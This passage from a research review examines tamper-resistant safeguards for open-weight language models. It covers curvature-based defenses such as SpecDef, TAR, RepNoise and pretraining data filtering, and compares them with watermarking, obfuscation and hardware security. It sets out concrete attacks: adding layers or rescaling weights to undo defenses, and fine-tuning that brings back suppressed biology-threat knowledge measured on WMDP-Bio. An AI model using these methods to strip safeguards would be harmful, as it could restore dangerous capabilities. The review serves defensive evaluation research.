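Here L is the curvature in the steepest direction. A training step with learning rate η multiplies a by 1 − ηL and b by 1 − η. If η is larger than 2/L, a grows with every step and training diverges. The attacker therefore needs a small learning rate, which makes b shrink slowly. With η set to 1/L, b halves in about 7 steps when L is 10 and in about 6,900 steps when L is 10,000.

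For Nesterov's method, which has the best possible guarantee among methods that use only gradients, the number of steps t needed to guarantee a good result on a simple bowl-shaped loss is

$$t\ \ge\ \sqrt{\frac{2L\,\lVert\theta_0-\theta_*\rVert^2}{\varepsilon}}-1.$$

In this formula, θ₀ is the starting point, θ∗ is the set of weights with the lowest loss, and ε is how close to that loss the attacker wants to get (not the perturbation budget). Raising the curvature a hundredfold multiplies the guaranteed number of steps by about ten. A language model's loss isn't convex, so the formula is only a guide to real attacks.

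SpecDef, the method that Rosati and colleagues derived from this, raises the curvature without changing the model's outputs. If a layer has a single weight of 3, for example, SpecDef replaces it with two layers whose weights are 30,000 and 0.0001. Their product is still 3, so the model gives the same answers. A training step that added 0.001 to the original weight would have been harmless, but adding 0.001 to the smaller new weight raises the product to 33, which ruins the model.

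Real layers are matrices, which stretch their inputs by different amounts, called singular values, in different directions. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values in a few layers by a chosen factor and, after each of these layers, adds another that cancels the effect. On a version of Llama-3.1-8B with its biology knowledge suppressed, a factor of 10,000 made every fine-tuning run diverge at all five learning rates tested. Scores on general benchmarks changed by no more than about one point, even with much larger factors. However, SpecDef blocks harmless fine-tuning just as well, which removes one of the main reasons to release a model's weights.

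### Undoing the defense by adding layers

An attacker who understands SpecDef can reverse it. The easiest way is to multiply the paired layers back together, as Rosati and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore asked whether a better-disguised version could be secure, and proved that it could not. Let n be the number of layers, θᵢ the weight matrix of layer i, σ₁(θᵢ) its largest singular value, and M the largest of these values in the whole network. An attacker who splits each layer into k layers can reach

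$$\max_i\ \sigma_1(\theta_i)\ \le\ M^{1/k}\quad\text{by adding at most }(k-1)\,n\text{ layers}.$$

Splitting layers leaves the model's outputs unchanged. If the largest value, M, is a million, splitting each layer in two brings it down to 1,000, and splitting each layer into six brings it down to 10. If training works normally at 10, the attacker needs to split each layer into k = 6. A defender who squares M, to a trillion, only raises the required k to 12. Each time the defender multiplies M by another million, the attacker's model grows by the same fixed amount.

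Experiments on small and mid-sized models supported this. On Llama-3.1-8B with one protected layer, a factor of 100,000 made fine-tuning fail, but an attack that added one layer brought WMDP-Bio accuracy to 62% in 130 steps. With a factor of a billion, the attack had to add three layers. When Rosati and colleagues protected every layer of a model with 360 million weights, undoing a factor of 10 million made the model about ten times larger than the protected version. It still needed only 9.3 gigabytes of memory, and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7.

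Athalye and colleagues used smooth approximations against image defenses for a similar purpose. Someone with the weights can do better than approximate, because they can rewrite the model in an exactly equivalent form that is easier to train.

### Which defenses the theorem leaves out

The theorem applies to methods that slow training by raising the maximum curvature while leaving the model's outputs almost unchanged. Rosati and colleagues showed that, under mild assumptions about the data and the network, any method that can raise the curvature without limit must do so through the weight matrices. Every such method is therefore open to the same attack.

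TAR and RepNoise don't belong to this class. Their largest singular values stayed at about 15 or below, close to those of the original model. In the main text, Rosati and colleagues write as though their result covers any method that makes harmful training slow, but in an appendix they say it does not rule out existing methods such as TAR and RepNoise as a class. The proof supports only the narrower statement in the appendix. It also doesn't cover a method that truly removes knowledge, because adding layers that leave the outputs unchanged can't restore missing knowledge.

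The same appendix examines how the existing methods work. In runs where RepNoise resisted the attack, the gradients became very small and the loss stopped changing, which is more like a vanishing gradient than an exploding one. Rosati and colleagues then raised the curvature of the defended models slightly, by a factor of 10 in 20 layers. The RepNoise model had stayed below 50% on WMDP-Bio for all 510 steps of the original attack, but after this change it reached 63% in 26 steps. The TAR model had scored 30% after 510 steps and now averaged 51% after about 70, though at least one run diverged. The attack on the undefended model also sped up, from 100 steps to 20, so part of the gain had nothing to do with the defenses.

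They also considered whether noisy gradients might be the cause, as with the randomized image defenses. If so, averaging over more examples should have helped the attacker, but it made little difference for most methods. They favor the hypothesis that the defenses make the loss unusually flat in the directions that harmful training must move the weights.

### Shared causes and new ones

| Cause | Defenses against adversarial inputs | Tamper-resistant safeguards |
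|---|---|---|
| Disrupted optimization | Missing, random, vanishing or exploding gradients | Very large early gradients in TAR; extreme curvature in SpecDef |
| Training against a narrow set of attacks | Training on weak attacks or a fixed list | 64-step simulated attacks in TAR; one collection of harmful examples in RepNoise |
| Weak tests | Searches that stopped too early or reused an unsuitable attack | Too few settings and data orders; averages that hid successful attacks |
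| Knowledge left intact | No direct counterpart | Harmless training restored abilities in TAR and RepNoise |
| Sensitivity to random seeds | Repeated attempts sometimes helped | The same attack failed with one data order and succeeded with another |

The most common of these causes is that only a narrow set of attacks is considered. All fifteen methods that Zloczower and colleagues reviewed relied on a limited model of the attacker, and Kuo and colleagues got past TAR and SEAM without any fine-tuning.

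Testing is weak for released models as well as research prototypes. According to Casper and colleagues, the technical reports for most leading open-weight models include no tampering tests. They know of only one leading model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release.

Sensitivity to seeds is only partly new, since repeated attempts also helped to break some image defenses. It matters more here because each attempt is a full training run, and developers are tempted to save money by doing only one. A more important difference is that knowledge can survive inside a safeguarded model. Predicting from the image record whether a new safeguard will fail therefore requires knowing whether it suppresses knowledge or removes it. TAR and RepNoise suppressed it, so their failures are much weaker evidence about a method that removes it completely.

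### The case for the early methods

The developers of these methods don't claim they are unbreakable. Tamirisa and colleagues write that tamper resistance makes misuse harder at first, that attackers can eventually get around it, and that it should supplement other measures. Qi and colleagues agree that the methods may make misuse harder in some cases.

The 2026 tests by Rosati and colleagues give an idea of how much more fine-tuning an attacker needs. The researchers applied the methods to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and counted the average number of fine-tuning steps needed to exceed 60% on WMDP-Bio.

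| Learning rate | No defense | RepNoise | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 93 | Not reached in 510 | Not reached in 510 |
| 0.000005 | 30 | 40 | 126 |
| 0.00001 | 20 | 30 | 66 |
| 0.00003 | 10 | 33 | 66 |

A developer who tested only the lowest learning rate would have reported that both defenses held. An attacker who can choose the learning rate needs about 66 steps against TAR, compared with 10 against the undefended model. TAR adds only about 56 steps, and even that overstates its effect, because the undefended model started at 48% and the TAR model at 29%.

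Tamirisa and colleagues fixed a known weakness in TAR. In early versions, attackers could recover the hazardous knowledge by fine-tuning first on the retain set and then on biology text, which raised WMDP-Bio accuracy to 58.7%. After the team added a 64-step version of that attack to the training, a 500-step version reached only 29.7%, and average accuracy across all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. The RepNoise developers similarly expect gains from larger sets of harmful examples and a more careful choice of settings, but such fixes only help future releases.

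Longer simulated attacks also helped. When the TAR team increased the inner loop from 8 steps to 64, the attacker's loss stayed high for longer. Adversarial training on images improved similarly when researchers trained against stronger attacks. However, the developer must run many more steps than the attacker. With 750 cycles of 64 steps, the developer runs 48,000 simulated steps. Simulating 1,000-step attacks would take 750,000, while an attacker runs only 1,000 per attempt. The developer may not have to simulate attacks as long as the real ones, since training against 64 steps gave fairly consistent protection against 500 in the team's own tests. If that ratio held for longer attacks, which nobody has yet shown, resisting 5,000 steps would require simulated attacks of 640 steps, or about ten times the original number of simulated steps in total.

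## Is dangerous knowledge that was never learned a different case?

TAR and RepNoise left dangerous knowledge in the weights and made it harder to reach. A developer can instead keep the knowledge out by removing the relevant documents from the training data. This option is the strongest reason to think the record of image defenses is too pessimistic a guide to tamper resistance.

An image classifier has to give the right answer for every permitted picture, so its developer can't protect it by taking an ability away. A language model, however, can lack one narrow body of knowledge and still be useful for nearly everything else. An attacker can only work with what the model contains and what they add themselves. If the model never saw a fact, and nothing it did see implies that fact, searching its weights won't find it. Rando and colleagues describe this as the motive for building models that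 resist fine-tuning, since attacks can't succeed on a model that lacks the necessary knowledge. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to filtered training data.

Even when a model has the knowledge, its safeguard may have a simpler task than a classifier, because it only has to prevent certain outputs. Rando and colleagues reply that attackers can rephrase or split up a request, and that some safeguards look for warning signs in a model's internal activations. Researchers once detected altered images in a similar way, and newer attacks defeated those detectors.

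This reply works well against a model that has the knowledge and withholds it, but less well against a model that lacks the knowledge. Such a model can't answer the harmless-looking subquestions either, unless the answers were in the text the developer kept.

### Forgetting and never seeing

The difference can be tested most directly in small image classifiers, because training a second one without the data in question takes little compute. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, trained a classifier on all of CIFAR-10, then applied various unlearning methods to make it forget 500 atypical pictures of airplanes. For comparison, they trained another classifier from scratch without those pictures. It classified about half of the 500 correctly, and several of the unlearning methods brought the first classifier down to about the same accuracy on them.

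They then fine-tuned both kinds of classifier on the remaining pictures, without any of the 500. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100% for classifiers that had unlearned them with Circuit Breakers or one of several other methods, but stayed near 50% for the classifier that had never seen them. Adding TAR as a second stage gave the unlearned classifiers no further protection. Methods that moved the weights far from their original values resisted this recovery much better, but reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures more.

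The contrast appears only with atypical pictures. When Siddiqui and colleagues removed typical airplanes instead, the comparison classifier, which was trained from scratch without them, still recognized them almost perfectly because it had learned enough from the other airplanes. Removing examples therefore removes an ability only if the model can't learn it from the remaining data. Atypical pictures also have little in common, so training the comparison classifier on 100 of the forgotten ones helped it only slightly with the rest. Documents about one scientific subject probably overlap more, so the missing material would be easier to teach.

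### Training without the documents

*Deep Ignorance*, by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, tested the idea on language models. They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents related to biological threats, then searched every training document for those terms. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two and went straight into the training data. The rest went to a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labeled documents to tell threat-related biology from other text. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. In the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every document containing two or more of the terms, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training.

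The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on the unfiltered data and the others on filtered versions, with other text added to keep the length the same.

A model can score 46% on WMDP-Bio by always picking the longest answer, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could guess from the answer options alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they showed no apparent loss of ability outside biology.

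The longest attacks fine-tuned the models for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of threat-related scientific text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text left the filtered models' scores unchanged but quickly undid Circuit Breakers. This matches what happened with the airplanes, since harmless data can restore suppressed knowledge but not knowledge the model never learned.

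Filtering gave no protection when the attacker supplied the knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues generated 1,000 questions from biology abstracts, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding Circuit Breakers prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can already find the right passage may gain little from the model. That is true of a simple lookup, but a capable model could still help a novice apply the passage.

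The argument from missing knowledge also doesn't extend to refusals or other tendencies. Other teams had trained models on data with toxic and harmful text removed, and O'Brien and colleagues found that one set of these models was not consistently harder to fine-tune toward harmful behavior. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, while a model can be toxic or compliant without knowing anything specific.

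### What a filter misses

A filter can remove every document on a subject and still leave some of the knowledge in the training data. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, give the example of GPT-2, which learned basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. They therefore removed individual tokens as well as whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject.

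They measured the effect by the computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, this was about 1/7,000 of the original amount after token filtering and about 1/30 after document filtering. Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models. Roland and colleagues found the same trend between 50 million and 5 billion parameters, so larger models did not make up for the missing data by inferring more from what remained. All these models are still far smaller than the leading ones.

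Exclusion worked less well in one biology case. *ViroBench* (2026) tested models trained on genetic sequences. One of them, AIDO.DNA-7B, was competitive at classifying viruses even though its training data included no sequences labeled as viral. The proposed explanation is that the model could have learned what viruses look like from stretches of viral DNA in the genomes of other organisms.

### One step from zero information

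Even if a filter misses nothing, an attacker might not need a long time to build the dangerous ability. In *Removing Information Content*, Rosati and colleagues prove that complete removal alone doesn't guarantee a long delay. They measure what remains with mutual information, which is zero when knowing one thing reveals nothing about another.

Their simplest example has a single weight, *a*. The input x is either +1 or −1, the correct answer y is always equal to x, and the model's output is ax. The developer releases the model with a = 0, so it outputs 0 for every input and reveals nothing about the answer. Because x² is 1, the loss on any example is

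$$\tfrac12(ax-y)^2=\tfrac12(a-1)^2.$$

The gradient is a − 1, which equals −1 at release. One training step with a learning rate of 1 gives

$$a_{\text{new}}=0-1\times(-1)=1,$$

and the model is now right every time. The weight could have been 0 because a filter had removed every example of the task, so the same proof covers filtered training data. No rule of the form "zero information means at least N steps" can hold with N above 1.

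A small change to the example gives the opposite result. Let the output be abx, with two weights. If a is 0 and b is 1, one step again solves the task. If both are 0, the gradient is zero and training never gets started. The model reveals nothing in either case, so the amount of information can't be what determines the speed. (Someone holding the weights could simply set b to 1.)

A model can also retain all the information about a harmful answer and still be slow to recover it. Suppose a model has a single weight, which is also its output. The weight starts at 0, and each training step moves it halfway to the correct answer. The model trains first on a harmful example, whose answer is either +1 or −1, and then on three harmless ones, whose answer is 0. The weight ends at +0.0625 or −0.0625. Its sign still reveals the harmful answer, but the output is nearly as far from that answer as if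 the model had never seen it.

Rosati and colleagues built a version of the one-step example on Pythia-160M, a small language model. They added a final component that output zero for every input and trained part of it to sort news stories into four topics. In the fastest setting, the model reached 70% accuracy after a median of one update. When they shrank a fixed matrix inside the component to 1.5% of its size, the model did not reach 70% in 500 updates. Raising the learning rate would have restored the original speed.

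None of this contradicts the claim that an attacker can't recover knowledge the model never had. In the one-weight model, the training example supplied the answer. The proof shows how little training a model may need when it already has the right features. Another experiment, on the small language model BERT-Tiny, illustrates this with a real task. A model that had learned the task and then gone through unlearning took about 252 updates to regain it. One that had received only general pretraining learned it in about 75, and one with random weights had not learned it after 1,000. General pretraining gave the model most of the preparation it needed, and filtering out one subject leaves nearly all of that in place. The comparison is imperfect because the unlearned model was also much better at a related task.

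This result applies to any guarantee based only on what can be observed in the released model, while their earlier result on convergence rates applied to defenses that deliberately slow training.

### Rescaling the filtered model

Rosati and colleagues then rescaled weights in two of the released *Deep Ignorance* models, the unfiltered one and the one with the strictest filter. They multiplied one set of weights (the queries) by a number α and divided another (the keys) by α, the same kind of rescaling that had sped up fine-tuning in a small unlearned model. The change leaves the model's answers the same, takes one pass over those weights, and requires no data.

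Rescaling does affect later training. Under plain gradient descent, rescaling with α = 8 is equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by 64 for the keys and dividing it by 64 for the queries.

The attack trained all the weights on 1,172 WMDP-Bio questions and their answers, in 293 updates. Another 100 questions served as a test. The figures are averages over three runs, except in the last column, which gives the median number of updates before accuracy on the training questions reached 60%.

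| Model | α | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on test questions | Updates to reach 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered | 1 | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered | 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

After rescaling, the filtered model matched the unfiltered one on the training questions. Rescaling in the other direction made the unfiltered model slower than the filtered one, although it had lost no knowledge. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance after accounting for scale.

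The slowed model is the more convincing half of the experiment, because one example is enough to show that a model can contain the knowledge and still appear to lack it under a standard attack. Slow fine-tuning is therefore poor evidence that knowledge is missing.

The evidence that filtering adds nothing is much weaker. The 69.3% comes from questions whose answers the attacker had just supplied, so it partly measures memorization. On the test questions, the rescaled filtered model was still 6 points behind. With only 100 questions, chance could produce a gap of that size, so the experiment can't show whether the two models ended up equally knowledgeable. The questions came from the full WMDP-Bio set, including those that a model can answer by picking the longest option. That trick scores 46%, about the same as the unscaled filtered model, so some of what the model learned may have been how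 the questions were written.

The comparison also favors the filtered model, since Rosati and colleagues gave it a scale that sped it up but tried only a slower one on the unfiltered model. By their own theory, a fair comparison would use the fastest version of each. Their three runs used the same pair of models, optimizer and learning rate, and differed only in the order of the examples. Most fine-tuning uses optimizers that adjust the step size for each weight, and these may respond differently to rescaling. The attack was also far shorter than the 10,000-step ones in *Deep Ignorance* and used quiz questions instead of scientific papers. In the body of the paper, Rosati and colleagues limit their conclusion to these runs and this budget, and say that filtering can still be useful.

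### The cost of teaching it again

If filtering means an attacker must teach the model what it never learned, its value depends on how hard that teaching is. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, measured this for models that learn from protein sequences. They trained models with up to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. On one task, predicting the effects of mutations, the filtered models improved with size only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones for viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins.

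Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored nearly all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this took at most 1.4 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the 315 billion used in the original training, and between $47 and $79 of compute. Smaller models cost much less to restore, so cost might become an obstacle for models far larger than these.

Fine-tuning on data that the filter had allowed, laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, also helped a little. It raised the correlation between the largest filtered model's predictions for viral mutations and experimental results from 0.141 to 0.214. The unfiltered model improved too and stayed 0.091 ahead. Related material can therefore replace only some of the missing data.

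Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the long fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50. They take those runs to show how much training is needed to recover the ability, whereas O'Brien and colleagues present the same figures as a measure of resistance. Both groups consider the computing cheap, and O'Brien and colleagues say that 300 million tokens is not a very large amount.

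They expect data to be the harder part. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and those contain only fairly harmless material. An attacker assembling dangerous material would need expertise that may be harder to get than computing time. This obstacle varies by subject. Most of the viral proteins that Maiwald and colleagues used are in public databases, so their filter mainly stops people who don't know where to look or how to fine-tune a model.

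A newer method tries to make the missing knowledge slower to teach. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents from the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the removed documents for one step that made the model worse at predicting such text. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers an attacker needed before the model predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered one. At about a billion parameters, the attacker needed 100,000 tokens for a model with filtering alone and 2.09 million for one trained with DETER. The advantage grew with model size, from about 3 times at the smallest size to about 20 times at the largest.

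Even the larger number is only about 0.01% of the tokens used in the original training. A hundred thousand tokens is roughly the length of a novel, which could hardly teach a model medicine. The filtered model probably learned the style and vocabulary of medical papers and drew on medical text that the filter had missed, so predicting the papers equally well doesn't show that it has as much medical knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi trained only one model for each setting and did not test a wide range of tampering attacks. Their method also adds suppression to filtering, so the extra resistance could depend on scale, as it did for the models that Rosati and colleagues attacked.

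The held-out-facts test can partly check the claim that certain facts are missing from a filtered model's weights, and the failures of image defenses have little bearing on it. The claim that teaching the model those facts will take thousands of steps needs different evidence, because it is about how well an attacker's training will go. Similar claims about many image defenses turned out to be wrong. An attacker who already has the documents may need only tens of dollars of computing to overcome the filter, but one who lacks them can't get the missing facts from the model.

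## Do other fields where the attacker holds the product compare better?

The attackers in the image studies knew a classifier's weights but could not change them. Other defenders have long shipped products that customers can take apart, including watermarked neural networks, programs with scrambled code, apps with hidden cryptographic keys, and smartcards. Attackers have broken most of these defenses too, but the exceptions help explain when protection lasts.

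### Watermarks in neural networks

Watermarking lets owners recognize stolen copies of their models. It is the closest of the four fields to tamper resistance because the watermark, like a safeguard, is usually trained into the weights.

In *SoK*, Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) tested eleven watermarking schemes for image classifiers, all of which their designers had called robust. They surveyed 29 methods a thief might use to remove a watermark, including some not previously tried against watermarks. Attackers and defenders could both choose their best settings. An attack succeeded if it made the watermark undetectable and lowered the classifier's accuracy by no more than five points.

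None of the eleven schemes was robust. On CIFAR-10, a thief could remove any of the watermarks and lose less than one point of accuracy. One scheme stored its message in the activations of particular neurons, so shuffling the neurons erased it without changing the classifier's answers. Another used the average of a layer's filters (small grids of weights). Subtracting part of that average from every filter and then fine-tuning removed the message. Lukas and colleagues found that many designers had tested only against weak attackers who didn't adapt to the scheme, a mistake also common in research on image defenses.

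No single method removed every watermark on ImageNet, but a combination did. The thief takes a network trained for another task and trains it to imitate slightly blurred versions of the watermarked classifier's answers. This takes about 23 hours of computing, costs $10, and requires at least half a million unlabeled pictures. Training a classifier from scratch takes 100 hours and costs $43. At nearly a quarter of the cost of retraining, this is expensive for a tampering attack, although thieves who know which watermarking scheme was used can often use a much cheaper one. Lukas and colleagues consider even the higher price too low to deter anyone, but they don't conclude that watermarking is impossible.

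Watermarks for open-weight language models have a similar record. These marks make a model slightly favor certain words, so that the owner can recognize its text. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, found that existing methods did not survive the changes that users commonly make, such as fine-tuning or merging a model with others. Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, did somewhat better by changing only the model's last layer, which turns its internal activations into a score for each possible next token. If U is the original layer and ΔW the mark, they release

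$$\tilde U=U+\Delta W$$

and keep U private. Anyone who had both layers could subtract one from the other and recover the mark, so the method doesn't work for a model whose original weights are already public.

Fine-tuning on about 60 million tokens of web text weakened all four marks in the comparison, though OpenStamp's remained the easiest to detect. After Bakshi and colleagues fine-tuned a marked Llama-2-7B to follow instructions, they could still detect all of its news-style text but only 70% of its answers to instructions, at a false alarm rate of 1%. Erasing the last layer and retraining it was a poor alternative for a thief, because even after 800 million tokens the model predicted text far worse than it had before the erasure.

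Other designers reported progress in 2026. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) presents the first watermark built specifically to survive merging. The mark in *ArmSSL* (2026), which protects image-processing networks, withstood attackers who knew its secret trigger, unless they damaged the network so much that it became useless. These results come from the designers' own tests, as did the claims for the eleven earlier schemes. *SEW* (2026) includes the more general claim that removing a robust watermark always makes a model less usable. That reduction can be small, as the loss of less than one point on CIFAR-10 shows.

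### Secret fingerprints

A fingerprint is a secret question that only the owner's model answers in a particular odd way. The owner can ask a suspect chatbot the question without seeing its weights. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) attacked ten fingerprinting schemes, assuming a thief who runs a stolen model as a public service. The thief knows how the scheme works but not which questions the owner will ask.

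Nine of the ten schemes failed on at least 94% of the secret questions, and the tenth failed on 65%. Many of the schemes rely on a memorized answer, which the model gives with unusual confidence. The thief's software can detect that confidence and block the most likely words. Other schemes use questions that look like gibberish, which a small language model can filter out. The chatbot usually lost less than 10% of its performance on ordinary tests. These are the attacks' best results against each scheme, and some depended on the model. One attack worked about 95% of the time on a Qwen model but about 70% on a Llama model.

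Most of these attacks left the fingerprint in the weights and only hid it from the owner. Hiding a behavior doesn't help a weight holder who wants harmful answers, because they need the model to output those answers.

Another way of proving ownership has held up better. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes a way to compare two sets of weights and decide whether one model descends from the other. The researchers tried to defeat the test 32 times, each time wiping one block of Llama-2-7B's weights and retraining it from scratch. The test still linked every altered model to the original. The researchers acknowledge that they can't try every possible disguise. The owner also needs to see the suspect's weights, which a thief running a private service won't provide.

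### Program obfuscation

An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but its code is unintelligible. The user holds the whole program, and the developer wants to protect something inside it, such as a key or a valuable algorithm. Ideally the result would be a "virtual black box", meaning that a person couldn't efficiently learn anything from the code that they couldn't learn by running it. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2010, first published in 2001) that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program.

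Their proof uses two secret random strings, α and β, each k bits long, and two small programs:

$$C(x)=\begin{cases}\beta & \text{if } x=\alpha\\ 00\ldots0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\quad D(P)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } P(\alpha)=\beta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

C gives away β only to someone who enters α. D takes another program P as its input, runs it on α and checks whether the result is β. The argument then goes as follows:

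1. Suppose someone can run C and D but can't see their code. They have to guess α to get anything but zeros from C. If k is 128, a trillion guesses succeed with a probability of about 3 in 10²⁷. D doesn't help, because they would have to write a program that turns α into β. They therefore can't tell C from a program Z that always outputs zeros.
2. Someone who holds the obfuscated code of C can give that code to D as its input. D runs it on α, gets β and outputs 1.
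3. If they do the same with Z, D almost certainly outputs 0. The person with the code can therefore tell C from Z.
4. A single program can contain both C and D, with a switch to choose between them, so the result also applies to obfuscating one program.

Better scrambling can't help, because the scrambled C still has to turn α into β. The argument needs an extra step for programs that accept only inputs of a fixed length, since the scrambled C might be too long for D to take as input.

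C and D are contrived, and Barak and colleagues don't rule out obfuscating some useful programs. They mention work on programs that accept only one secret input, such as password checks. Such a program can store a one-way transformation of the password, which is enough to check a guess but doesn't reveal the password.

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs have the same size and compute the same function, no efficient algorithm should be able to tell their obfuscated versions apart. They showed that an efficient obfuscator of this kind would hide the difference between two programs essentially as well as any other obfuscator could. Cryptographers have since constructed such obfuscators in theory, but they are far too slow for a program as large as a language model.

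A fast version would be valuable for safeguards. Suppose model A knows a dangerous fact but never reveals it, whatever the prompt. Model B has the same size and gives the same answers, but it never learned the fact. If both were obfuscated, nobody could efficiently tell them apart, so no practical attack on A's weights could recover a fact that an attack on B's could not. But if even one jailbreak gets the fact out of A, the two models no longer compute the same function and the guarantee doesn't apply. At best, ideal obfuscation would limit someone who holds the weights to attacking through inputs, and such attacks beat all twelve of the language-model defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested.

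The same obfuscator would also remove some watermarks. If a mark leaves a program's outputs unchanged, obfuscation makes the marked program indistinguishable from an unmarked one, so the owner can no longer find the mark.

### White-box cryptography

AES is a standard cipher that encrypts data with a secret key. A payment or video app may need such a key on a phone that an attacker fully controls. White-box cryptography tries to hide the key in the app's code, usually by merging it into tables of precomputed results and disguising the values that pass between the tables.

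By 2017 attackers had broken every published design. The organizers of WhibOx (2019), a contest between designers and attackers of these programs, explain that some companies therefore use homemade designs and keep the techniques secret. Designers in the contest can also submit a program without explaining it, and anyone can download it and try to extract the key.

Attackers broke all the programs in the 2017 WhibOx contest. *Security assessment of WhibOx 2017 candidates* (Treff, 2019) counts 94 submissions, one of them invalid. Most lasted less than a day, and the winner lasted about four weeks. In 2019, three programs were still unbroken when the contest closed, according to the results slides (WhibOx, 2019). Researchers later broke that year's three winning programs with a faster attack.

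The organizers then switched from AES to ECDSA, a method for signing digital messages. A program earns more points the longer it stays unbroken, and an attacker who breaks it can claim the points it has at that moment. The top designers and the top attackers finished with the same score at both WhibOx (2021), with 20.39 points, and WhibOx (2024), with 224.03, so attackers evidently broke the leading program both times.

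These programs are vulnerable because they have to use the key in their computation. An attacker can run the program on many inputs, record the values that appear in memory, and compare them with the values AES would produce for each guess at one byte of the key. The correct guess stands out statistically. A 128-bit key has 16 bytes with 256 possible values each, so the attacker needs at most 4,096 guesses instead of 2¹²⁸. Treff classes this as an automated attack, which needs little understanding of the code. More elaborate disguises can make the statistical analysis harder, which is probably why a few programs lasted longer.

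Key extraction is easier than tampering in one respect, because the attacker no longer needs the program after stealing the key, which fits in 16 bytes and works anywhere. Someone who tampers with a language model still needs a large, working model afterward.

### Tamper-resistant hardware

A smartcard keeps its key inside a chip that uses the key but never outputs it. The attacker may own the card and can probe the chip, but the key is behind a physical barrier. Anderson and Kuhn (1996) concluded in *Tamper Resistance* that trusting this barrier was problematic. Attackers routinely broke smartcards, and Anderson and Kuhn found weaknesses even in what a government signals agency had called the most secure processor generally available.

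The cost of an attack still varied widely. According to USENIX's *Tamper Resistance*, a report on the conference session, Kuhn divided attackers into clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders and funded organizations. Anderson and Kuhn's follow-up paper, *Low cost attacks on tamper resistant devices*, put the price of a state-of-the-art chip laboratory at millions of dollars and discussed attacks that need much less.

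Modern security ratings specify the resources an attacker is assumed to have. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying security products, evaluators score an attack by the time, skill, inside knowledge, access and equipment it requires. A product earns a high rating if they find no practical attack that scores below a high threshold. As with the TL-15 rating for safes, an attack that requires more resources than the rating covers doesn't refute it.

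A device can also survive because few people want to break it. Anderson points out that phone owners have no real motive to attack their own SIM cards, whereas pay-TV cards are a more serious case. Open-weight models are more like pay-TV cards, since some users want what the safeguard blocks.

The better results for hardware don't carry over easily to model weights. Opening a chip takes equipment and can destroy the chip, and if every card has its own key, the attacker has to start again with the next one. A model is a file that an attacker can copy for free before each attempt, and one altered copy will serve everyone who downloads it.

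### The fields side by side

| Field | Who holds the product? | Can the defender patch it? | Must the attacker keep it working? | Can the defender withhold a secret? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input robustness | The developer, if it hosts the model; the image attackers had the weights | Yes, if it hosts the model | The attacker doesn't change the model | Little; the image defenses had to work without secrecy |
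| Model tampering | The attacker | Only in later releases | Yes, well enough for the harmful task | Only knowledge the model can run without |
| Watermarks | The thief | Only in later releases | Yes, since a ruined copy has no value | Yes, the information used to detect the mark |
| Program obfuscation | The user | Only in later versions | No, learning what it hides is enough | No, if the program needs the secret to run |
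| White-box cryptography | The app's user | Yes, with app updates and new keys | No, the key is enough | The design, but not the key |
| Tamper-resistant hardware | The cardholder | Partly, by replacing cards and blocking old ones | Usually not, once the key is out | Yes, behind a physical barrier |

Watermark removal matches tampering in more of these respects than adversarial inputs do. The attacker has the weights, can change them, can't be forced to update and wants a useful model at the end. But someone removing a watermark already has all the model's abilities and only needs to erase a trace of its origin, while someone attacking an unlearned model has to restore an ability. The watermark record is therefore a better guide to refusal training than to unlearning, because the attacker only needs to remove the model's tendency to refuse.

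### What a developer can withhold

In several of these cases, protection lasted longest where the attacker lacked some secret information. OpenStamp's owner keeps the original layer, a password check doesn't contain the password, and a chip puts a physical barrier around its key. White-box programs, by contrast, have to contain the key in usable form, and attackers keep finding it.

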